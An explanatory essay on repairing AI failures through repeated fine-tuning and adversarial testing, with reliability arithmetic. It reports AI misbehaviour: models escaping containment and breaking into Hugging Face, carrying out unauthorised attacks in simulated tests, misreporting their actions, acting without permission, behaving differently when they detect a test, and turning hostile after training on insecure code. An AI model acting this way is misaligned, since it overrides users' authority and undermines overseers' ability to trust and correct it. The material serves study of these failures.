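After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. The word had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. These figures are a rare public measurement of how behaviour changed from one released version to the next. The change had not shown up as a drop in any test score, and it did not seem alarming at the time.

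The creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the choices was "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times

as many goblins as in the rest of ChatGPT.

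The system prompt could explain some playfulness, but not why mentions of goblins were increasing from version to version. OpenAI compared how the reward signals had scored answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had also unintentionally rewarded those words, giving higher scores to the answers that contained them in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

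OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Even so, as the creatures became more common during training in answers with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, and the reward did not penalise the habit when the prompt was absent. OpenAI also describes a possible feedback loop in which the model produces answers with goblins, the company reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

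In March 2026 the company withdrew the Nerdy personality, so users saw fewer mentions of goblins from GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered the creature words out of training data. A word filter can remove good examples too, and most uses of "frog" in the data turned out to be legitimate.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. When staff noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company added an instruction against it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which prohibits mentioning any of a list of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

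The instruction suppressed the symptom, but the tendency was still in the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back. Removing the reward addresses a cause, but only for models trained after the change. It also takes longer to verify, and OpenAI's account of 29 April 2026 includes no measurements from a model trained without the reward. A developer may reasonably do both, but a successful instruction may hide evidence that the underlying problem remains or has spread to another product that lacks the instruction.

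### Forgetting and regressions

A fix can also damage something that worked before. Researchers call it *forgetting* when a model loses a skill because later training changed the weights that supported it. This happens in both ordinary fine-tuning and long sequences of weight edits. The usual precaution is to mix other data into the training, but how well this works depends on which data is used.

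de la Fuente and Conmy measured forgetting in Qwen3-32B, a larger open model. The fix was a set of answers, written by Claude, that made the model less likely to act out of self-interest in two kinds of fictional scenario. One tested for murder and the other for exfiltration, which means copying data out of a system without permission. After this training, Qwen did worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that had nothing to do with the fix. The researchers then repeated the training with ordinary instructions mixed in, answered by Qwen itself. This technique, called *replay*, restored most of the lost accuracy, and the better behaviour remained.

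Two variations failed. When Claude Sonnet answered the ordinary instructions instead, the science score did not recover. So the answers had to resemble what Qwen would have written; good answers to general questions were not enough. When the researchers added Qwen's own answers only after the fix was complete, the science score recovered but the fix began to weaken. The developer therefore has to protect the old skills during the fix, because trying to restore them afterwards may undo it.

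Further training can erase a fix without visibly damaging the model. In the same study, later fine-tuning on harmless data could bring back the old behaviour while general abilities stayed intact. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning and even grew. But their reinforcement learning also aimed at harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the fix. A developer whose next update teaches programming or mathematics can't assume the fix will survive, and needs to keep the old failure cases in the test suite.

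Developers can easily miss regressions even when they look for them. The safety fixes in the study by Chen and colleagues all passed its check on general abilities, yet the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test had 200 prompts, so each score was uncertain by roughly 6 points either way. A model failed the check only if the uncertainty ranges before and after training did not overlap, which required a drop of about 11 to 13 points.

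Most of these drops could be chance individually, but together they are hard to dismiss. If the fixes had no effect on this skill, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall in only one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such studies. Some of the fixes started from the same model and so shared a baseline score, which makes the true odds somewhat less extreme. A larger test, or a comparison of the old and new answers to each prompt, would detect smaller losses. The check could rule out a collapse, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but it could not show that nothing had got worse.

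### Emergent misalignment

In the most extreme cases, training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour almost everywhere. De la Fuente and Conmy cite work by Betley and colleagues from 2025 as evidence that narrow fine-tuning can have unexpectedly broad effects. In the best-known experiment, models learned to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, they sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed hostility towards people in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

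The training data contained no such advice and no hostile remarks. The model may have produced them because the flawed code fits a general tendency to harm the user as well as it fits a narrow habit of writing flawed code, just as one corrected answer fits several rules for counting letters.

Nobody would choose such data to repair a model, but a large set of corrections can contain bad answers by accident, particularly if another model wrote them and nobody checked. Held-out programming tasks would reveal the insecure code but not the hostility. To detect the broader change, the developer would have to talk to the model about subjects other than programming.

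## What repeated rounds of finding and fixing have achieved

Developers usually go through more than one round of fixes. In each round, they search the current model for failures and train it on corrected answers. Questions that caused failures in one version may no longer do so in the next. Whether failures become rare depends on how many failure modes each round removes and how many the training introduces.

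A developer can track progress in three ways:

- *Error on ordinary inputs* is the residual error rate in normal use.
- *Error on past failures* is the share of collected failure cases that the new version still gets wrong.
- *Search effort* is the time, or the number of attempts, that a tester needs to find a new failure.

These measures can show different amounts of progress. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on 200 words whose letters it had miscounted. The new version miscounts only 10 of them, so the error rate on past failures falls from 100% to 5%. A tester who used to find a miscounted word in two minutes now needs ten minutes. But users of a general chatbot rarely ask for letter counts, so the error rate on ordinary inputs hardly changes. Another tester, who asks the chatbot to reverse words, may find a failure on the first attempt.

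The error rate on past failures also tends to exaggerate progress, because the collection includes only cases the model got wrong. If a model gets certain questions wrong half the time and the developer collects its failures, the unchanged model will answer about half of them correctly on a second run. The developer therefore has to rerun the old version and compare the new version with that result instead of with a 100% error rate.

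### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

The clearest controlled test of the loop is *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021). It used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. To fit many rounds into a short time, the researchers used only ten paragraphs, all from old books. One was about the physicist Michael Faraday, and a sentence from the last round was "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts."

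A round took about a day and produced 550 sentences:

1. Paid workers wrote sentences about a paragraph and saw the model's answer to each one. They earned a bonus for every sentence that fooled the model and passed the next step.
2. Other workers labelled the sentences without seeing the intended answers. A sentence stayed in the collection if three workers agreed on it, or four out of five after a disagreement.
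3. The researchers trained the model further on everything collected so far, and the workers faced the new version in the next round.

Two comparison groups did the same work in parallel. One wrote against the starting model, which never changed, and the other wrote sentences without seeing any model. After 20 rounds, each group had written 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 to 7,700 had passed the checks.

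As hoped, workers fooled the updated model less and less often. The rate for the model that was not updated stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the decline was not simply due to workers running out of ideas.

To measure accuracy, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new test sentences about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. The model trained on sentences from the updated-model group was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, with an error rate of about 16% compared with about 21%. For the first four rounds, however, ordinary sentences gave the best results, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that hunting for failures was a waste of money. That may explain why, as Wallace and colleagues recount, an earlier study with a single round found gains only on test questions that people had also written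 to fool a model.

The researchers then trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the finished collections.

| Sentences used for training | ALBERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None from the study | 69.1% |
| Written without a model | 83.1% |
| Written against the fixed model | 84.6% |
| Written against the updated model | 85.8% |

ALBERT gained 14 points from training on ordinary sentences about the ten paragraphs, and less than 3 more from training on sentences written to fool a model. Just over 1 of those extra points came from updating the model after every round. A sentence written to fool a model cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues considered the extra money well spent.

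The workers who faced an improving model seem to have helped by writing different sentences. Their sentences were longer, averaging 12 words instead of 10, and used a wider vocabulary. They also contained fewer accidental clues. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, could guess the answer 70% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary sentences. But the sentences written against the fixed model had equally few clues, so having fewer clues cannot explain why updating the model helped.

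Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy had begun to level off. After about 700 training examples on each paragraph, the best model trained in the loop still made more than twice as many errors as human workers, who were right 93.2% of the time. We would expect accuracy to level off if each remaining failure mode was rare, but RoBERTa-large, the 2019 model they used, may also have been too weak to learn the rest.

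Twenty rounds of repair improved the model on the ten paragraphs but had no measurable benefit outside them. On two public tests with other texts, all three trained models did about as well as the starting model. This limit matters at least as much as the 26%, because a developer of a general chatbot can't choose ten paragraphs in advance.

### Redwood's filter for injuries

In some uses, even one failure is unacceptable. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a harmless stand-in for such a use, built by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model wrote the next sentence for short pieces of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. Letting such a sentence through counted as a failure.

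The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled examples. Three rounds of attack followed, with retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote story passages with injuries that the classifier missed, such as ones that it could recognise only by inference. This gave about 1,500 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, paraphrased those passages. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also missed, and this gave about 12,500 more.
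3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave about 4,900.

The researchers removed some of the original training examples to keep the total the same for every version, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples, not the number.

| Version | Injuries missed on ordinary inputs | Time to find a failure by hand | Time with the tool |
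|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 2 of 2,447 | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 2 of 2,447 | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The effort needed to find a failure doubled, but the error on ordinary inputs did not change. The test of ordinary inputs used 100,033 passages from the same source as the original training data, and the first version of the classifier missed only two injuries, so there was almost no room to improve. Ziegler and colleagues point out that their best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss.

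Most of this reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence it scored above about 0.2%, so it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm here because the story model could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

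The experiment also offers evidence on whether fixing failures is "whack-a-mole", with each fix creating a new failure. The researchers tested each version of the classifier on the passages that had fooled the others. The final classifier caught many that had fooled its predecessors, while passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as well. Most of the failures that testers found at the end had therefore been there from the start, rather than being created by retraining. This is fairly good news for developers, because the number of failures can fall if fixes don't replace old ones with new ones. However, the evidence comes from one small classifier with one narrow task, and training a chatbot can have much wider side effects.

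### What a longer search can and cannot show

A search that takes twice as long is evidence that the failures these testers knew how to find had become about twice as hard to find, but it doesn't show how many failures remain.

With the search tool, contractors still needed only 26 minutes to find a failure in the final classifier. At that pace, fifty contractors working for eight hours would find more than 900. Searching by hand took 44 minutes, up from 20 before any of the retraining, so the tool undid most of the gain for anyone who had it.

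The failures found also depend on the testers' tactics. As the classifier improved, the contractors' examples became milder and more ambiguous. One researcher rated a sample for severity without knowing which version each passage had fooled. The worst example against the original classifier made clear in dialogue that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final version only hinted that someone's father had died. Serious failures remained, however. Redwood's own staff attacked the classifier with the same tool and found worse examples, including direct injuries, partly because they used different tactics.

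Finally, the time a tester takes to find a failure is not a reliable measure of how often users will encounter it. A tester may need an hour to find a failing question that thousands of users ask every day, or only a minute to find one that nobody else would ask.

Other researchers had meanwhile made searching much faster. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, a system in which a language model proposes tests and a person checks and organises them and steers the model towards better ones. Once users have found enough bugs, they fix them, for example by fine-tuning, and then test again. In experiments on eight tasks, people using AdaTest were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as people using existing methods. The tasks differ from Redwood's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a fivefold improvement in searching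 would more than offset a doubling in search effort. Ribeiro and Lundberg also report that users fixed bugs without adding new ones, which is encouraging, although it can only cover the kinds of bug that somebody tested for.

### Users as the testers

A developer can also run the loop on a live product. Users try the current version, and the developer trains the next one on their reactions and releases it to the same users. Unlike Wallace and colleagues or Redwood, the developer gets inputs from ordinary use, so nobody has to invent test questions and the most common problems get the most attention.

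But users' approval is then both the training signal and the measure of success, as it partly was in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a small bias can build up over many rounds. In the model of sycophancy described earlier, suppose that each round of training starts from the previous round's version and multiplies the odds of agreeing with a user's false belief by 1.5, and that users' preference for agreement stays equally strong.

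| Rounds of training | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why it is risky to compare each version only with the one before it. A rise from 20% to 27% might pass a release test, and so might each later rise. Also comparing every version with a fixed early one would reveal the drift.

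A less risky use of live feedback is to turn complaints into tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October 2026 update to two of its models, has a separate heading for performance on cases flagged by users. Such a test measures the error on past failures, so it can confirm that a known problem has gone, but it leaves out failures that users didn't notice or report.

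### OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face break-in

The most recent accounts of repeated repair come from developers themselves and involve higher stakes than a story filter. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, as Free Press Journal recounts in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. This is a failure of scope, in which a model does something its task did not authorise.

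OpenAI responded partly with a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the intended limits. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when running without the public product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

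The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got the opposite ranking. Before the release, it ran simulated cybersecurity tasks, which harmed no real system, and counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests, in none.

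| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AI Security Institute: completed an unauthorised attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests measure slightly different things. The institute counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could score worse without attempting more of them. It also ran the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. But in some runs the model kept attacking after being told that everything not listed was off limits. In others, it took an action after writing in its reasoning that the action was outside the permitted scope.

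OpenAI modelled its test on a known incident, so the 0% is closer to an error rate on past failures than to one on held-out cases. It is good evidence that the model had stopped failing in that way, but the institute's figures are good evidence that it still failed in a similar one. None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they answer, and competitors can use the text of that reasoning to train copies that lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an automated attacker that tries to extract this reasoning and adapts its attempts to the defences. The attacker's average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated ones.

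An adaptive attacker is a harder test than a list of old attacks, because a defence that had only learned the list would fail against it. The improvement is large, but OpenAI combined training with classifiers and protections in the software through which customers reach the model, and the figure doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI also used its own attacker, so an outsider with different tactics might do better or worse. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would still succeed about twice on average.

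### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October.

In OpenAI's short public explanation, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Most of the details come from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. It reported that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, for instance by misreporting which actions it had taken. It also reported that the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking for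 permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to Free Press Journal.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports Jain's remark that the model had also improved by being less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The two may well be connected, because a reward for finishing hard tasks also favours answers that finish them by ignoring a limit, unless the scoring detects and penalises that. If so, the scope failures were a side effect of fixing laziness, though neither OpenAI nor the press reports establish this.

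Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported a perfect result for GPT-6 Astra on its new scope test. Either the good behaviour did not fully carry over to the next version, or the test was too narrow to reveal the problem. The institute's results make the second explanation plausible, but both could be true.

The internal tests did block a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had released an update despite its testers' unease, but this time it held back a finished model. The decision did not cover the whole 6.1 generation, however. A day later, Wheatley (2026) reported on a cheaper 6.1 model in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*.

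InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Journal's report, reports that OpenAI intended to train the underlying model further with reinforcement learning, build later GPT-6 models from it, and study the root causes of its problems.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the company had also paused training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off their internet access. That measure prevents certain failures during training but doesn't change the model's tendency to attempt them.

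OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' abilities and safety tests, accompanied the release. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so at least part of that problem remained in the version that OpenAI considered good enough to release.

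In the same release that greatly improved defences against extracting private reasoning, the new models also became worse at resisting jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, similar scores for the two versions could hide worse behaviour by the newer one in ordinary use.

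## The arithmetic of rare failures

Wallace and colleagues stopped after twenty rounds of repair, and OpenAI has published results for only a few versions of its models. How much a developer could achieve by continuing for much longer depends on whether most of the remaining errors come from a few common failure modes or a great many rare ones. A small mathematical model shows how much this matters. Its numbers are invented, and its assumptions are more favorable to the developer than real conditions are.

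### Two chatbots that start at 1%

Suppose a chatbot has failure modes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A query from ordinary use triggers mode i with probability pᵢ, and no query triggers more than one mode. The developer notices every failure and immediately makes a fix that removes the whole mode and changes nothing else.

The probability that mode i has not come up in N queries is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. In that case the mode is still there and adds pᵢ to the residual error rate. The expected residual error rate after N queries is therefore

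R(N) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, summed over all modes.

The first chatbot has 100 failure modes, each affecting one query in 10,000, for a total error rate of 1%. After 50,000 queries, each mode has a 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67% chance of having gone unnoticed, so the error rate has fallen to 0.67% of 1%, or about 0.007%.

The second chatbot also starts at 1%, but it has infinitely many modes, each rarer than the last, with pᵢ = 0.00608/i². The most common one affects about six queries in 1,000, the tenth affects one in 16,000, and the hundredth affects one in 1.6 million.

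| Queries so far | First chatbot (equal modes) | Second chatbot (ever rarer modes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.90% | 0.22% |
| 50,000 | 0.007% | 0.031% |
| 5,000,000 | practically zero | 0.003% |

The second chatbot improves much faster at first, because its most common failure mode causes 61% of its failures and the developer finds that mode almost immediately. It stays ahead until about 33,000 queries. A developer who compared the two after 1,000 queries would wrongly conclude that the second is easier to make reliable.

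By 50,000 queries, the developer has made about 99 fixes to the first chatbot and has almost finished, but has made only about 30 to the second. Over the next 4.95 million queries, the developer makes roughly 280 more fixes to the second chatbot, which together cut its error rate by a factor of ten.

### How the returns diminish

The second chatbot follows a *power law*, in which the probability of a mode falls as a fixed power of its rank: pᵢ = c/iᵃ. The exponent a has to be above 1, or the probabilities of an endless list would add up to infinity. With a smaller a, the rare modes make up a larger part of the total.

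After N queries, the developer has probably seen the modes with a probability well above 1/N and missed most of those well below it. The border lies where c/iᵃ = 1/N, at mode number

k = (cN)^(1/a).

The modes beyond k have a combined probability of about

c/(k + 1)ᵃ + c/(k + 2)ᵃ + … ≈ c/(a − 1) · k^(−(a − 1)).

Putting in the value of k shows how the residual error rate depends on the number of queries:

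R(N) is proportional to N^(−(1 − 1/a)).

For the second chatbot after 50,000 queries, the border is at about mode 17, and the modes beyond it add up to 0.035%. The full sum gives 0.031%, so the shortcut is good enough.

The number of fixes grows in proportion to k. This gives the price of cutting the error rate to a tenth, once the most common modes have gone:

| Exponent a | Queries needed | Fixes needed |
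|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as many |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1.1 | 10¹¹ times as many | 10¹⁰ times as many |

A developer with many users could manage this increase in queries once or twice if a = 2, but nobody could if a = 1.1. A third chatbot with a = 1.1, also starting at a 1% failure rate, would still have a rate of 0.64% after 50,000 queries and 0.42% after 5 million.

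### The same sum in other fields

Hutter (2021) studied the same sum in *Learning Curve Theory*. Researchers had found that the errors of large neural networks fall as a power of the amount of training data, and he wanted the simplest model that would behave this way. His learner memorises labelled items, such as words, and makes errors only on items it has never seen. An unseen item in his model corresponds to an unfixed failure mode here. If m items are equally common, the expected error after n examples is about e^(−n/m), which falls very fast, like the first chatbot's. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α + 1, the error falls as n^(−α/(1 + α)), which is the result above with a = α + 1.

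Such power laws are common in language. Hutter plotted the first 20,469 words of a book and found that more than half of the different words appeared only once. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1, the worst case in the table. But any real list of words is finite, and once a learner has seen nearly all of it, the error falls faster than a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same contrast for learning in general, where improvement is exponential in uniform surroundings but follows a power law when rare situations form a heavy tail.

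Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", mainly because his learner cannot generalise from one item to a similar one. He still believes the model captures a true reason for the observed power laws. The repair model has the same weakness because each fix removes exactly one mode.

Software engineers used similar assumptions to put a limit on how bad things can get. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, noticed that a fault can't contribute much for long. A common fault soon shows itself and gets repaired, while a very rare one does little harm. In the terms used here, a mode's expected contribution p(1 − p)ᴺ is largest when p is about 1/N, where it comes to 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. With M modes in total,

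R(N) ≤ M/(eN), approximately.

This limit holds whatever the individual probabilities are. For the first chatbot after 50,000 queries, it is 0.074%, about eleven times the actual figure. In an experiment with three programs that had 31 faults between them, most measured times to failure were longer than the theory's predicted minimum.

The limit is useful only if M is not too large. With a billion failure modes, it stays above the original 1% failure rate until the chatbot has answered about 37 billion queries. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that with infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would not change the failure rate.

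### Weaker assumptions

Developers don't notice every failure. If only one failure in 200 leads to a report, as in the earlier example, 50,000 queries reveal only as many failures as 250 would if every failure were reported. The first chatbot's failure rate would still be 0.98% and the second's 0.46%, and the developer would need 10 million queries to get the results in the first table. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may receive that many in a short time, so a low reporting rate mostly delays corrections, as long as the rate is the same for every failure mode.

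It is rarely the same. If a tenth of the original errors are flattering falsehoods that nobody reports, R(N) never falls below 0.1%, however many queries come in. Failures in ordinary software go unreported too. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that users of office programs often can't tell a software failure from their own misunderstanding and blame themselves. Bugs in functions that few people use are also hard to find, and fixing them earns the producer little profit.

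Fixes also fail sometimes. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the developer tries again whenever the failure comes back, every mode takes twice as many queries to remove, on average. At a = 2, that leaves 41% more errors at any given point, which is tolerable. It is worse if some modes can't be fixed at all, because their probability stays in the total permanently. RESCUE's mixed repair left about half of Qwen's known failures uncorrected, and nobody has shown that further attempts would have corrected them.

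A fix that removes several modes at once helps the developer. If each fix to the second chatbot removed ten neighbouring modes, such as numbers 11 to 20, the error rate after 50,000 queries would be 0.01% instead of 0.031%. Single fixes would take 500,000 queries to reach that rate. But the exponent would be the same, so the next tenfold cut in the error rate would still require multiplying the number of queries by the same factor.

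The developer would gain far more from fixes that also work on failures much rarer than the ones they were made for. If each fix removed 1% of all other remaining errors, common or rare, 100 fixes would remove 63% of the rare errors, even though nobody had seen them. A model that learned to count letters properly, instead of memorising the answers for particular words, would show a similar improvement on every word it had not yet seen.

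*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this hope. It contrasts Hutter's learner with one that works out the hidden rules that generate the data. For one family of artificial data, the second learner's error barely changes until there are enough examples to recognise the rules, then drops quickly. Experiments with neural networks confirmed this curve. Whether a few hundred corrections can teach a language model a rule depends on the rule. Training GPT-4o on r's, for example, helped it with m's but hardly with a's.

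Fixes also add errors. Suppose that each fix to the second chatbot creates a new error rate of 0.000001, or one query in a million, and that the developer works from the most common mode downwards. Fix number k removes 0.00608/k² and adds 0.000001. The two are equal when

k = √(0.00608/0.000001) ≈ 78.

At that point the old modes still contribute about 0.0077% and the fixes 0.0078%, so the error rate is near 0.016%. Every further fix adds more errors than it removes. After 309 fixes, the rate would be back up to 0.033%, compared with 0.003% if the fixes were perfect. The first chatbot is hardly affected, because each of its fixes removes 100 times as much error as it adds, and 100 fixes leave its error rate at 0.01%.

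The developer could try to fix the new errors too. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a fault introduced by a repair matters little in the long run, because further use will expose it as it exposed the old one. That may suit a program in which a bad repair leaves one new bug, but a side effect of training may be spread thinly over thousands of unrelated inputs, leaving the developer no single fault to find and repair. The harm per fix of one in a million is an invented figure, and the results are sensitive to it. If it were 100 times smaller, the break-even point would move from fix 78 to fix 780, and the lowest error rate would be about 0.0016%.

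The probabilities pᵢ change when people use the chatbot for new things. A failure mode that once affected one query in a billion may affect one in 1,000 after a company builds the model into tax software. Bishop and Bloomfield expect a burst of failures each time people start using software in a new way, and their limit applies again only after people have used it that way for long enough.

### Adams's IBM faults

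Faults in ordinary software cause failures at very different rates. In 1984, Edward Adams published a study of nine widely used IBM products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his figures, with the faults sorted by how long a user would wait, on average, for one to cause a failure. The table gives the averages over the nine products.

| Average wait for a failure from one such fault | Share of faults | Share of failures users see |
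|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 16 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.6 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each affect a single user once in 5,000 years. IBM learned of them only because so many customers ran the same programs. These rarest faults made up between 31% and 34% of the faults in each of the nine products, even though the products were as different as an operating system and a compiler.

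Fixing the most frequent 1.4% of the faults would prevent 53.7% of the failures, while fixing the rarest 61.6% would prevent only 2.9%. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) takes the study to show that a small proportion of the faults causes most failures in use. This helps a developer who wants a decent product, but one who needs to remove the last 3% of failures still has to find most of the faults.

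Adams advised customers against installing every fix, partly because fixes introduce new errors. Once a program had some hundreds of months of combined use across all its users, he thought a typical customer would do better to deal with most newly found faults only when they caused trouble. Cobb and Mills go further, claiming that he traced most failures to earlier attempts at repair. They had a reason to stress this, because they were arguing for a way of writing software that avoids debugging. In Redwood's machine-learning classifier, by contrast, most of the failures that testers found at the end had been there from the start.

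Cobb and Mills also use the table to compare two ways of looking for faults. One tests every path through a program and finds rare faults as readily as common ones, while the other draws tests at random from expected use. They calculate that, per fix, the second method is 21 times as effective at lengthening the average time to failure. An automated search for any question a chatbot gets wrong resembles the first method, and it may fill the developer's list with failure modes that users almost never encounter.

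No single power-law exponent fits the table. Each class is about 3.2 times as frequent as the next rarer one, so under a power law the number of faults would grow by the same factor at every step towards the rarer classes. In Adams's data, the factor is about 2.5 between the two most frequent classes but only 1.2 between the two rarest. The first factor would fit an exponent near 1.3. The growth may really slow among rarer faults, or many of those faults may not have been detected.

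The evidence is also old and limited. Jones (2020) calls the data set tiny in *What do we know about software reliability?*, but says it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had those records because it charged by machine use.

### Koopman's heavy tail

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) applies similar arithmetic to road testing of self-driving cars. He imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both then drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix whatever goes wrong.

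The first car has 100 possible surprises, and each turns up once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the engineers see every one about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles. In the same billion miles, the engineers see about 1% of them. After those repairs, the second car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

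Within each example, all surprises are equally common, so the second car's trouble doesn't depend on a power law. It arises because the average distance between occurrences of any one surprise is much longer than the test. The second car would improve as fast as the first did after some hundreds of billions of miles, but nobody will drive that far. Koopman estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

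Koopman was cautious at first about claiming that real roads resemble the second example. The slide that shows a heavy tail has a question mark in its title, and his 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* says only that such a tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. By 2026 he was more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he expects a heavy tail and doubts that training will solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

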